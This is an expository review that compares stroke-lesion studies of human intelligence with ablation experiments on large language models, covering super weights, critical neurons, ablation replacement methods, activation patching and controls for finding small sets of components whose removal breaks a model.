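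In a follow-up with the same 80 patients, *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence* (2018), Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues used this reasoning to test whether complex thought depends on language. Language regions and multiple-demand regions lie side by side in the frontal lobes, so a lesion there often damages both. To separate the two systems, they used brain scans from healthy people to count, for each voxel, how many of 63 people used it in a demanding memory task and how many of 220 used it when reading sentences. They then estimated how much of each system every patient had lost, giving more weight to voxels that more of the healthy people had used.

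They measured the effect of the damage by comparing each patient's current fluid intelligence score with an estimate of their original score, predicted from age and a reading test. The correlation between this change and damage to the multiple-demand system was −0.304, meaning that people with more damage tended to have lost more. For damage to the language system, the correlation was 0.043, which is practically zero. Verbal fluency, measured by how many words a person could list for a given letter in a minute, correlated at −0.275 with damage to the language system and did not fall with damage to the multiple-demand system.

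Squaring the correlation of −0.304 gives about 0.09, so damage to the multiple-demand system accounted for only about 9% of the variation in patients' loss of fluid intelligence. Verbal fluency also depends partly on fluid intelligence. Woolgar and colleagues removed that part statistically before running the comparison, so it is less surprising that damage to the multiple-demand system did not predict what was left. The result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that adults reason with their language system, but it leaves open whether children need language to develop the ability to reason.

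Sozer and colleagues mapped the brain areas linked to visuospatial ability, processing speed, language and memory, first with g included in each score and then with g removed. The maps were significantly less similar to one another with g removed. For example, two patients both scored low on visuospatial ability. One had damage on the right side of the brain, in an area linked to that ability. The other had damage on the left, in an area linked to g, and the apparent visuospatial problem disappeared when g was taken into account.

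### Lesions compared with brain scans

In much of the research on intelligence and the brain, researchers scan healthy people and look for features that go with high test scores. For example, Gläscher and colleagues, in a passage Bownds quotes, mention a study in which people whose white matter was in better condition in one tract had higher IQs. Better connections may have made these people more intelligent, but good health or a stimulating childhood could also have improved both their white matter and their IQs.

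Lesions give stronger evidence because the damage came before the test, and a person's skill at puzzles doesn't determine where in the brain a stroke occurs. Cipolotti and colleagues make a similar point about scans of brain activity, which they say "do not imply causal efficacy". A region may be active during a task without being needed for it. For example, scans taken during language tasks often show activity on both sides of the brain, but the lesions that affect language are usually on the left.

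Stroke damage also follows the blood vessels, so certain neighbouring regions tend to be damaged together. A lesion map can then link low scores to a region that doesn't affect them, only because the region next to it does. Cipolotti and colleagues tried to deal with this by separately modelling which regions were often damaged together and which damage went with low scores.

Lesions can also make an important region look unimportant if another part of the brain takes over its function. Fiez and Stoodley note that language can survive remarkably well when surgeons remove a young child's left hemisphere, although researchers still believe, with good reason, that the left hemisphere normally handles most language. In such cases, a scan of an intact brain may better show what the region usually does.

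### A microprocessor with one broken transistor

It is hard to know how far to trust lesion methods when nobody knows how the brain works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried them on the simple processor from an early Atari console, which engineers understand completely. In a simulation of its 3,510 transistors, the tiny switches that make up its circuits, they forced one transistor per trial to stay on permanently and checked whether the processor could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. A game counted as started if its first picture appeared.

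Breaking any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Breaking any one of another 200 stopped two games, and breaking any one of another 186 stopped only one. Breaking any one of the rest, about 45% of the total, made no difference.

A brain region may support many behaviours even if damaging it stops only one of those tested. A neuroscientist might well conclude that the region was responsible for that one behaviour, but the same reasoning would label a transistor the Donkey Kong transistor if breaking it stopped only that game. Jonas and Kording call this "grossly misleading", because the chip's transistors make up circuits for basic operations, such as adding two numbers, that any program can use. For example, if a transistor helps with one kind of subtraction, and Donkey Kong is the only game tested that needs this subtraction before it draws its first picture, breaking the transistor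 will stop only Donkey Kong in the test, though it would also ruin a tax program that used the same operation.

Double dissociation does not solve this problem. If removing one transistor stops Donkey Kong but not Space Invaders, and removing another does the reverse, the results meet the definition of a double dissociation. We can infer that the two games rely on partly different transistors to start up, but neither transistor is specialized for either game.

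It would be just as wrong to call 45% of the transistors useless, because some may be needed later in the same games or by other programs. Others may have backups, which methods such as Shapley values are meant to account for.

Defenders of lesion studies can reply that the games were a bad test, as the maze was for Lashley. Starting a game involves many different operations, and Jonas and Kording agree that breaking transistors would have told them more if the processor had been repeating a single calculation, or if they could have controlled exactly which instructions it ran. Neuropsychologists try to do something similar by giving patients many tests and separating out what the tests have in common, but no test of a human being isolates one operation as well as a line of code can.

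A processor is also an unusually unfavourable case for these methods, because it uses the same circuits for every game and the games differ mostly in their software. Jonas and Kording accept that a large mammal's brain has far more specialised parts. They still doubt that this makes the methods reliable, because even the best-understood areas of the brain contain many kinds of cells that do different things.

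A modest defence of lesion studies is that they can correctly identify what a system needs without explaining how the system works. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014) imagines a neuropsychologist who studies a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. All the computers with faulty displays have damaged video cards. She correctly infers that a computer needs its video card to display things properly, but she still doesn't know how the card produces a picture.

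*Multivariate lesion behavior mapping of general cognitive ability* (2020) mapped general cognitive ability (g) in the brain using 402 patients with long-standing lesions, then used the map to predict the cognitive problems of 101 other people who had recently had strokes. The most important site on the map was a place where several white matter tracts meet. The map could not show what the signals passing through that site were doing, but its predictions still held up in the new group.

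## Choosing what to remove, what to put in its place and what to compare it with

Researchers working on an artificial network have to decide which parts to damage and how, whereas those studying stroke patients can't choose where the lesion is. In most experiments on artificial networks, they choose a kind of component, rank the components of that kind by how important they seem, change the top-ranked ones, measure what the network can still do, and compare this with the effect of changing other components. Each of these choices can make an ability look more or less concentrated than it is.

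### Choosing a unit and counting it

Parameters are the smallest units, so removing one is a precise intervention, but a model has billions of them. Attention heads and layers are few enough to test one at a time, but each may have many different functions. Neurons are a compromise between parameters and these larger components. Their outputs also vary with the text, so a researcher can replace a neuron's output with one it produces on another text.

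A network may spread one concept over many neurons, so some researchers prefer to study learned features. They find these with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite neuron outputs as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary feed-forward neurons can work just as well. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject–verb agreement.

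What a reported fraction means also depends on the choice of unit. Qin and colleagues identified five critical neurons in Llama-3-8B and gave their share as 2.21 in every 100 million, which implies a total of about 226 million neurons. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call keystone neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same layout, and counted 1,245,184 neurons in total.

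Ji and colleagues treat each row or column of certain matrices as a neuron. They include four attention matrices in each layer and two feed-forward matrices, the up-projection and the down-projection. Their total matches the following sum:

32 × (2 × 14,336 + 2 × 4,096 + 2 × 1,024) = 1,245,184

Each of the model's 32 layers has a feed-forward block with 14,336 intermediate channels. This rule counts each of those channels twice, once where the up-projection writes to it and once where the down-projection reads from it. The other terms are the attention channels. The total varies even within the paper, because a table of random removals lists 144,064 neurons as 10% of the model, which implies a total of about 1.44 million.

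Qin and colleagues identify a neuron by its layer and its position in that layer, but they do not explain how they reached their total. That total is about 180 times the count by Ji and colleagues and far exceeds the number of channels in the model. They may have counted each channel once for every token of a text, but this is a guess.

| What counts as a neuron | Total for this model layout | Five neurons as a share of the total |
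|---|---|---|
| Channels in the middle of the feed-forward blocks | 458,752 | 0.0011% |
| Rows or columns of six matrices per layer (Ji and colleagues) | 1,245,184 | 0.0004% |
| Total implied by Qin and colleagues | About 226 million | 0.0000022% |

The share in the top row is about 500 times the share in the bottom row, although the number of critical neurons is the same. Without a counting rule, a tiny fraction may therefore reflect the choice of denominator more than the network. The count also changes if we count parameters instead of neurons. Every neuron in the count by Ji and colleagues has 4,096 parameters, so the 30 keystone neurons that they report for Llama-3.1-8B contain about 123,000 parameters.

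### Ranking the components

Researchers cannot test every set of components, because there are more than 10²⁸ ways to choose just five neurons from 1,245,184. Instead, they give each component a score that takes little computation, and ablate only those with the highest scores.

The simplest score for choosing which neurons to remove is the size of a neuron's output. Ji and colleagues gave each model four prompts, one each for general knowledge, mathematics, programming and a multilingual task. They averaged the absolute value of each neuron's output over the model's response, and selected the neurons that ranked near the top of their own matrix on all four prompts. This method needs only one response per prompt, and zeroing a large output usually changes the residual stream more than zeroing a small one. But later layers may depend more on a small output than on a large one.

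Qin and colleagues measured sensitivity to noise instead. They added random noise to the vectors that represent the input text, made 100 noisy versions, and scored each neuron by how much its output changed:

score = average of |output on the clean text − output on a noisy version|

This shows how strongly the input affects the neuron, not how strongly the neuron affects the model's answer. They tested the neurons' effect on the answer by setting neurons to zero in order of their scores. In three models with about 70 billion parameters, zeroing only a few neurons in this order caused a collapse, while zeroing even 1,000 neurons ranked by activation size or gradient size raised perplexity much less. Ji and colleagues did cause a collapse by ranking neurons by activation size, but they ranked them within each matrix and usually removed more.

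A third score estimates the effect of a planned intervention. It uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the model's score for an answer changes when the neuron's output changes slightly:

predicted effect = gradient × (replacement value − normal value)

If the gradient is 0.5 and the researcher plans to replace an output of 6 with 2, the predicted effect is 0.5 × (2 − 6) = −2. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory essay about experiments on a model with 2 billion parameters, shows why both the gradient and the change in output matter. It compares a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas with the same prompt about San Francisco. Most neurons either had different outputs on the two prompts but didn't affect the choice between Austin and Sacramento, or affected the choice but had nearly the same output on both prompts. Multiplying the gradient by the difference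 in output picks out the few neurons that differed between the prompts and also affected the choice.

The prediction can still be wrong, because a gradient describes only small changes. In one of the essay's experiments, the predicted shift towards Sacramento was 7.70 units and the actual shift was 5.71. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, give this limitation as a reason to prefer ablation to gradients for measuring importance. For example, if a neuron's output is so high that small changes to it don't affect the next step, the gradient is zero, but removing the neuron might still change the answer.

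The method used to rank parts of a network should also suit the intervention. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that gradient-based rankings that did well when researchers swapped values between inputs did much worse when they set values to zero.

### Four replacement values

A transformer has no "off" setting for a neuron. The next layer still needs a number, so the researcher has to supply one. Li and Janson compare several ways to do this. Let A(x) be the component's normal output on input x, and a the value that replaces it:

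- zero ablation: a = 0
- mean ablation: a = E[A(X)]
- resample ablation: a = A(X′), where X′ is another input drawn at random
- optimal ablation: a = the constant that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

Here M(X) is the intact model's output, M(X, a) is its output with the component set to a, and L measures how different the two are. Zero ablation needs no data. Mean ablation keeps the component at its average value, and resampling uses only values that the component produces. Optimal ablation searches for the constant a that makes L smallest.

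For example, a neuron outputs 4, 6, 6 and 12 on four equally common inputs. Each one-unit change in its output changes the model's score by one unit, and the damage is the average absolute change in the score.

| Replacement | Value | Changes on the four inputs | Average damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 4, 6, 6, 12 | 7 |
| Resampled | 4, 6, 6 or 12, at random | Depends on the draw | 3 |
| Mean | 7 | 3, 1, 1, 5 | 2.5 |
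| Optimal | 6 | 2, 0, 0, 6 | 2 |

Resampling can't do less damage than the best constant, because its damage is the average of the damage done by the constants it might insert. Always inserting 4 does 3 units of damage, always inserting 6 does 2, and always inserting 12 does 5. Since 6 appears twice among the four possible draws, the average is (3 + 2 + 2 + 5) ÷ 4 = 3. Li and Janson prove this for any replacement that does not depend on the input.

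All four replacements remove the neuron's information about which input the model received. But zero ablation does 7 units of damage and optimal ablation only 2, so at least 5 of the 7 units come from using zero as the replacement, not from losing the information. Li and Janson call the loss of information "deletion" and the harm from a misleading replacement "spoofing". Spoofing may make the model treat one input as another, or create a combination of values that never occurred in training.

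Zero is a combination of this second kind for the neuron in the example, because its output never falls below 4. Suppose a later neuron responds only when this output is below 3. It does not respond in normal use, so training has not shaped its response to be useful. After a zero ablation, it responds to every input and adds a meaningless number to the residual stream. This may make the model collapse even if the first neuron carried very little information.

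Li and Janson measured this difference in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model read about Mary and John going to a store and Mary giving an apple to someone, and had to supply "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. So for a typical component in this task, spoofing caused nearly nine tenths of the damage from zeroing.

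Optimal ablation takes more work, because the best constant for one component depends on which others the researcher has removed. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, starts from the mean, adjusts it in up to 1,000 small steps and keeps the version that does best on separate examples. Some spoofing can remain even with the best constant. Optimal ablation also measures only how well the model could do without the component's information. Someone who wants to know how easily a fault could break the model may learn more from zero ablation.

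### When the replacement value matters

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama made an early comparison of replacement values in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024). They set randomly chosen attention neurons in four models to zero, the mean, a resampled value, or the value that the neuron produced most often, which they called peak ablation. Mistral 7B predicted 60.1% of tokens correctly when intact. When half of its attention neurons were replaced, accuracy fell to 51.3% with peak values, 49.7% with means, 48.0% with zeros, and 18% to 27% with resampled values.

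Resampling did the most damage in Pochinkov and colleagues' experiment, whereas zeroing did more damage than resampling in Li and Janson's. The results probably differ because the experiments drew replacement values from different inputs and tested different components. Li and Janson used other sentences of the same type, while Pochinkov and colleagues used random characters, random tokens and generated text. Most of the attention neurons that Pochinkov and colleagues studied also had outputs centred on zero, so zero was a fairly normal value for them.

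Newer comparisons support this explanation. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) measured how much accuracy several models lost under zero and mean ablation. In five models whose average outputs were almost zero, the losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, whose average outputs are often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541. The choice hardly matters for single parameters, because the average parameter is so close to zero. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), the damage from replacing parameters with their matrix's average was typically within about 2% of the damage from zeroing them.

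Strong effects often remain when the ablation method changes. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) selected the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern of specialised neurons in a model with 32 billion parameters whether it replaced their activations with zeros, means or values from a contrasting input.

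The choice can make a much larger difference when researchers replace most of the network. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only the components that seemed responsible for a prediction and replaced everything else. The prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacement values were zeros and in 3% when they were resampled. Zeroing appears less damaging here because it also removes the many components that normally lower the predicted token's score.

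### Activation patching

Researchers can also take the replacement value from one particular input. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs, record a component's output on the first and insert it while the model processes the second. The two inputs usually differ in one respect. In the task with Mary and John, for example, only the names might differ. Patching a component that tracks the names would then have a larger effect than patching one that tracks grammar, whose output would be nearly the same on both sentences.

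The direction of the swap matters. Inserting a value from a disrupted input into a normal run tests whether the model needs the component's normal output. Inserting a normal value into a disrupted run tests whether it is enough to restore the answer. Researchers can express the second result as a share:

share recovered = (P_patched − P_disrupted) / (P_normal − P_disrupted)

Li and Janson tested a larger version of GPT-2 on sentences about facts, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris. The model assigned the correct answer an average probability of 30.6%, which fell to 12.3% when they added noise to the words naming the subject. A component that raised it to 21.5% would have recovered about half of the loss.

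The method of disruption affects how concentrated the facts appear to be. With noise, restoring a group of five neighbouring attention layers recovered at most 20.2% of the loss, and groups in the middle of the network recovered 7.0% on average. When Li and Janson replaced the subject with an optimal constant instead, one group recovered 42.6% and the middle groups averaged 1.7%, so the same network looked much more specialised.

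Patching and zeroing can give opposite results for an enabling condition. If a neuron outputs 50 on every input, setting it to zero may ruin the model's output, but patching in its value from another input changes nothing, because that value is also 50. Patching is good at finding components whose output helps determine which answer the model gives, but it can miss components the model needs for every answer.

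Patching also depends on finding suitable pairs of inputs. Li and Janson point out that these can be hard or impossible to construct for more general behaviour. There is no obvious way to change a question so that answering it requires no intelligence while keeping everything else the same. The two inputs also share most of their words, so a patched value may still carry useful information about the original input, which would make the component look less important than it is.

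### Deciding how much damage counts

Researchers can score a damaged model against the correct answers or against the intact model's answers. Li and Janson use the intact model's answers, which also reveals changes that cancel out in average accuracy. Scoring against the correct answers makes more sense if the claim is about ability.

To find a smallest set, researchers also have to decide when a model counts as broken. Qin and colleagues stopped removing neurons when perplexity had risen tenfold. Qwen2.5-32B reached that threshold after 45 neurons were removed, but had not reached a hundredfold rise after 1,000. A DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters had three critical neurons whether the threshold was tenfold or a thousandfold. The DeepSeek result is more convincing because it does not depend on the exact threshold.

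### Would a search find a powerful few in any network?

If components differ at all in their effects, a search for those with the largest effects will find some, so it is hard to know what a small, powerful set proves. A network might have a million components whose removal causes harm that follows a bell curve centred on zero, with no special group among them. The 100 most harmful to remove would average almost four standard deviations above the mean, while 100 random ones would average about zero. If the effects are additive, removing the top 100 would do far more harm than removing 100 random ones, even though the network has no core.

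A random control, in which researchers remove the same number of components at random, therefore shows only that the ranking works. It is still essential, because removing random components can also lower performance. When Ji and colleagues removed as many random neurons from Qwen3-8B as it had keystone neurons, its score on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 94.2% to 63.8%, though its score on MMLU hardly changed. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* found that mean ablation of the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.88% and mean ablation of random units lowered it by 5.82%, so most of the loss did not depend on which units were selected.

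A random control also needs more than one draw. Qin and colleagues removed 1,000 random neurons from one type of feed-forward matrix in a small Llama model, and repeated this 100 times. Perplexity rose from 17.9 to an average of 112.8, with a standard deviation of 191.4. A few draws must have done far more damage than the rest, so a conclusion based on a single draw would depend heavily on which neurons were picked.

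Testing on fresh data helps to rule out luck. If the differences in the imaginary network were only measurement noise, removing the top 100 would do no more harm on a new text than removing any other 100. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* selected units on 500 pairs of sentences and tested them on another 500. Qin and colleagues chose neurons using a single passage of 30 tokens and measured perplexity on two large collections of text. Their search was also unlikely to find a damaging set by chance, because it went down the ranked list and so tried very few sets.

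Ji and colleagues repeated their selection with five separate groups of prompts. For each pair of groups, they divided the number of neurons selected with both groups by the number selected with at least one. The average overlap ranged from about 74% to 97% across models. This shows that the same neurons have large outputs on different prompts, but a neuron could be reliably active without being important.

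Real differences between components will appear again in fresh data even if they follow a bell curve, so researchers also need to show that the effects are more concentrated than ordinary variation would produce. They can do this by plotting the damage as they remove components, first in ranked order and then in random order. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing 90 keystone neurons reduced four benchmark scores to zero, while random removal did not bring all four to zero until about 10% of the neurons were gone. Independent effects that followed a bell curve would be unlikely to produce such a large gap.

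Removing the selected components may still do more damage only because of where they are in the network. Removing an early layer can severely impair a model, for example, so removing a neuron from an early layer may do more damage than removing the average neuron. A layer-matched control removes random neurons from the same layers as the selected ones, and ideally from the same matrices. Ji and colleagues matched their random neurons by type of matrix but, as they describe it, not by layer. With those neurons removed, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored between 45.0% and 49.8% on the competition problems, compared with 49.6% when intact.

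A control can match the removed neurons in size as well as number. Ji and colleagues also removed as many neurons with unusually large parameters as there were keystone neurons, which lowered the competition mathematics score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 74.8% to 10.8%. The model did not collapse completely, but the drop suggests that size explains much of the damage in that model. However, they chose the keystone neurons by the size of their outputs, and neurons with large parameters may not have equally large outputs. A stricter control would change other neurons until the residual stream had moved as far from its normal value as it does when the keystone neurons are removed, and then check whether the model still worked.

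## Finding the smallest set whose removal breaks the model

Several research groups have searched language models for the smallest set of components whose removal makes a model lose nearly all of its measured abilities. Some of the sets they found contain only a single parameter, a handful of neurons, or three experts out of more than six thousand. The experiments test only whether the model needs these components.

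### Removing single parameters

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one of Llama-7B's roughly 7 billion parameters to zero. They call this parameter a super weight. The model's average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%. Guessing would score about 29%, because four of the tests have four options per question, two have two, and one asks for a missing word, which is almost impossible to guess. The model therefore lost more than four fifths of its advantage over guessing. On the missing-word test, its accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5%. Its perplexity on web text rose from 7.08 to 764.

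As a control, they zeroed 7,000 other large parameters, some larger than the super weight. Average accuracy fell by only about one point, to 69.2%, so size alone does not explain the collapse.

They found the super weight by running the model on a single prompt and looking for extreme values. In a feed-forward block, each output of the down-projection matrix is a sum of products:

output j = Σₖ (weight jk × input k)

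If one input and the weight that multiplies it are both far larger than the rest, their product makes up nearly all of the output. For example, an input of 100 and a weight of 1 add 100 to the sum, while an input of 1 and a weight of 0.01 add 0.01. The position of a spike in the inputs therefore identifies the weight's column in the matrix, and the position of a spike in the outputs identifies its row. The researchers removed each super weight they found and searched again until the largest spikes were mostly gone.

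Yu and colleagues found three or fewer super weights in most of the models they examined, and at most six, in Phi-3-mini. Fine-tuned versions of two models had super weights in the same positions as the originals. Without its super weight, Llama-7B gave more probability to very common words and punctuation. After the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the altered model gave its highest probability, 9.0%, to "the".

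Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal on ten models. In five of them, they report zeroing the positions that Yu and colleagues had published, and perplexity rose at least several hundredfold in all five. On ARC-Easy, a four-option science test, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B fell from about 80% to about 25%, the score expected from guessing, and Phi-3-mini fell from 81.9% to 34.3%. For the other two of the five, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, the paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers used the published positions or ranked weights by size.

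In the remaining five models, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest down-projection weights, and accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. These results are evidence against finding super weights by size, but they leave open whether the five models have any, and so whether Subramanian and colleagues are right to conclude that super weights are not universal. Yu and colleagues had already shown that most large parameters are harmless to remove, and they located super weights by spikes in activations.

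Other researchers did find small sets that break some of the same models. One of the five was Llama-3.2-3B. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, brought its scores on most of their tests close to zero by removing about 1,500 parameters, or one in every two million. They gave each parameter this score:

score = −weight × gradient

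The gradient here is the gradient of the model's prediction error. Removing the same number of parameters chosen by weight alone or by gradient alone did much less damage.

This is the earlier formula for predicting an ablation's effect, with zero as the replacement value. Removing parameters with very negative scores should improve the model, but removing those with the lowest scores broke the models, as did removing those with the highest. The score seems to identify sensitive parameters but not to predict the effect of removing them, which is the weakness of gradients that Li and Janson pointed out.

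Datta and colleagues also found most of these parameters in the last layers, whereas super weights are mostly in early layers. A model may therefore have several kinds of weak point, and a search method will find only the kind it is designed to find.

### Removing a few neurons

Qin and colleagues searched 21 models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, silencing the neurons most sensitive to noise, one after another, until each model's perplexity had risen tenfold. This took between 3 and 45 critical neurons, and the number had no clear relation to model size. Three were enough in both the smallest model and the largest. The damage also varied. Silencing three neurons in Gemma-7B raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 9.98 to about 6 × 10²¹, whereas silencing 45 in Qwen2.5-32B raised it from 7.40 to 101. "Collapse" reasonably describes the first result, but the second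 model may still have been able to do a good deal.

Several checks suggest that the critical neurons are a stable property of each model. In a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters, the search found the same three neurons from 16 texts in five languages. Two earlier Llama models of the same size, which had been trained differently, also broke when the researchers removed the seven neurons found in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The results hardly changed when the researchers ran the calculations at higher numerical precision, so rounding errors do not explain them.

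Most critical neurons were also in one kind of component, the down-projection matrices of the first and last few layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, silencing four critical neurons raised perplexity from 13.5 to about 387,000, while silencing the 1,000 highest-ranked attention neurons raised it only to 14.8.

Partial removal can have surprisingly little effect. Qin and colleagues found that halving the outputs of the seven neurons in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct raised perplexity from 5.54 to 6.09, while cutting them to 30% of normal raised it to 2,194.

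They also ran seven benchmarks on three models with 70 billion parameters or more, and every score fell to zero. A model could score below chance on MMLU-Pro because answers had to follow a fixed format, but some of the other tests were very lenient. The programming test counted any recognisable piece of code, whether or not it worked. One mathematics test gave credit for signs of step-by-step working, such as "first" or "therefore", without checking the answer. Zeros on these tests mean the models had stopped producing anything that looked like an attempt. The sample answers are consistent with this. When asked for the capital of France, the damaged Llama model printed a row of backslashes.

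Ji and colleagues started with neurons that had large outputs on all four of their prompts. They silenced a growing share of these keystone neurons and measured the effect on four benchmarks covering the same abilities. They were looking for a set whose removal would make the benchmark scores collapse, so the informative result is how few neurons that took.

Breaking Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct required silencing 90 neurons, a reported 0.0072% of the total. Its scores fell to zero from 71.3% on MMLU, 49.6% on competition mathematics, 79.2% on multilingual mathematics and 53.2% on programming. When 90 random neurons were silenced instead, the scores were 70.6%, 48.6%, 77.0% and 54.5%, respectively.

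Silencing random neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered its competition mathematics score from 94.6% to 58.0% but did much less harm to its MMLU score. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern. This may simply be because long calculations are easy to disrupt.

Ji and colleagues also checked whether the model broke only because they had set the neurons to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they replaced each keystone neuron's output with its average over a response, or with its value at the first token of the response. They also replaced each keystone neuron with a random one from the same matrix. All four scores were zero every time. Setting the neurons to zero was therefore not an especially damaging choice, although a constant value for each neuron may still have been a poor substitute.

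Six models appear in both studies, which makes it possible to compare the sets:

| Model | Critical neurons | Perplexity | Keystone neurons | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 3 | 18.2 → 1.76 million | 69 | 23.2 → 65.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 4 | 17.7 → 1.58 million | 42 | 17.8 → 807 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23 | 61.1 → 1,280 | 563 | 72.8 → 391 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10 | 9.75 → 96,400 | 1,077 | 12.6 → 561 |
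| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3 | 34.6 → 5,590 | 2,090 | 20.1 → 7,781 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 3 | 17.6 → 281,000 | 126 | 27.2 → 31,526 |

All the perplexities are for Wikipedia text. The keystone sets are 10 to 700 times larger than the sets of critical neurons, yet removing them raised perplexity less in five of the six models. If the keystone sets contained all the critical neurons, we would expect removing them to do at least as much damage. The two methods therefore probably found different sets, although differences in how the researchers defined and silenced a neuron could also explain some of the gap.

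### Removing experts and parts of vision-language models

In a mixture-of-experts model, the equivalent question is whether a few experts matter much more than the rest. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded the largest output of each expert's down-projection matrix and picked out the experts with extreme values in the layers where massive activations form. Massive activations are extremely large, nearly constant values that appear in a few channels at a few tokens.

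This picked out 3 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, one in each of three neighbouring early layers. Removing them lowered the average score on nine tests from 70.2% to 55.0%. When the model was set to reason at length before answering, its average on a harder set of tests fell from 69.4% to 4.0%. In DeepSeek-R1, removing 10 experts reduced the average from 75.6% to 1.8%.

Su and colleagues used two strong controls, an ordinary random one and a layer-matched one, and the averages stayed within half a point of normal in both. But an expert has millions of parameters, so this effect is much less concentrated than that of a super weight.

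Models that process images as well as text have similar weak points. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, asked two such models to describe pictures of ten kinds of object. Silencing the same four neurons in the language part of LLaVA-1.5 raised perplexity at least 3,600-fold for every kind of object. Making InstructBLIP collapse required silencing between 1,000 and 14,400 neurons, depending on the kind of object.

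The gap may come more from the search method than from the models. Lu and colleagues ranked LLaVA's neurons by the size of their outputs, but ranked InstructBLIP's by output size multiplied by the gradient. InstructBLIP's language model is also fine-tuned from Llama, and Yu and colleagues found that fine-tuning leaves super weights in place. Removing a few neurons, or even one parameter, might therefore break InstructBLIP too. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to find the smallest set.

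### When perplexity and accuracy disagree

A model that has truly collapsed should do badly on every measure. In several of these experiments, one measure collapsed while another hardly moved:

| Model | What was removed | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 2 super weights | 9.59 → 42,024 | ARC-Easy: 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 experts | 8.70 → 59.86 | ARC-Easy: 79.5% → 76.1% |
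| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning at length | 3 experts | 8.70 → 59.86 | AIME 2024: 80.0% → 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 experts | 3.33 → 5.18 | AIME 2024: 79.3% → 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 126 keystone neurons | 15.74 → 19.53 | MMLU: 82.1% → 0% |

AIME is a difficult mathematics competition.

OLMo-7B became thousands of times worse at predicting text but still answered most of the science questions correctly. Subramanian and colleagues attribute this to how they scored the test. They calculated the probability the model gave each of the four options and counted the most probable one as its answer, without having it write one. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 8% and each wrong option 1%. If damage divides all of these by a million, perplexity rises sharply, but the right option is still the most probable, so the model is still marked correct.

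The removal therefore seems to have ruined OLMo-7B's ability to produce text but spared much of its scientific knowledge. Its score fell from 48.3 to 35.5 points above chance. OLMo-7B may also have retained more than the other models because the removal was incomplete. Yu and colleagues list four super weights for a version of OLMo-7B, and Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two. When they zeroed both of the weights listed for OLMo-1B, its accuracy fell almost to chance.

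DeepSeek-R1 shows the opposite pattern. It could no longer solve any AIME problems, but its perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18. This means the probability it typically gave to the right next token fell from about 30% to 19%.

One likely reason is that a perplexity test gives the model the real token after each prediction, so a mistake does not affect later predictions. When the model writes its own answer, it has to continue from its mistakes. If the chance of an error that ruins the answer rises from 0.1% to 2% per token, the chance of writing 300 tokens without one falls from 74% to 0.2%.

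The damaged models' answers support this explanation. Su and colleagues found that on a set of competition mathematics problems, the models repeated themselves in nearly every answer until they reached the length limit. They conclude that the models had entirely lost the ability to reason, but a model that can't finish an answer scores zero even if it could have worked out the next step from a correct beginning. With the same three experts missing, Qwen3-30B-A3B lost only 3.5 points on ARC-Easy, where it didn't have to write anything. On GSM8K, where it had to write out short calculations, its score fell from 89.6% to 42.4%. GSM8K also requires more reasoning than ARC-Easy, so this comparison cannot fully separate the two explanations.

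Qwen3-8B's score of exactly zero on MMLU again suggests a problem with the answer format. Ji and colleagues prompted the model to end each MMLU answer with a line in a fixed form, and the damaged model had probably stopped producing that line. Its perplexity was barely higher than after random removal, which raised perplexity to 17.15 and left the MMLU score at 82.4%.

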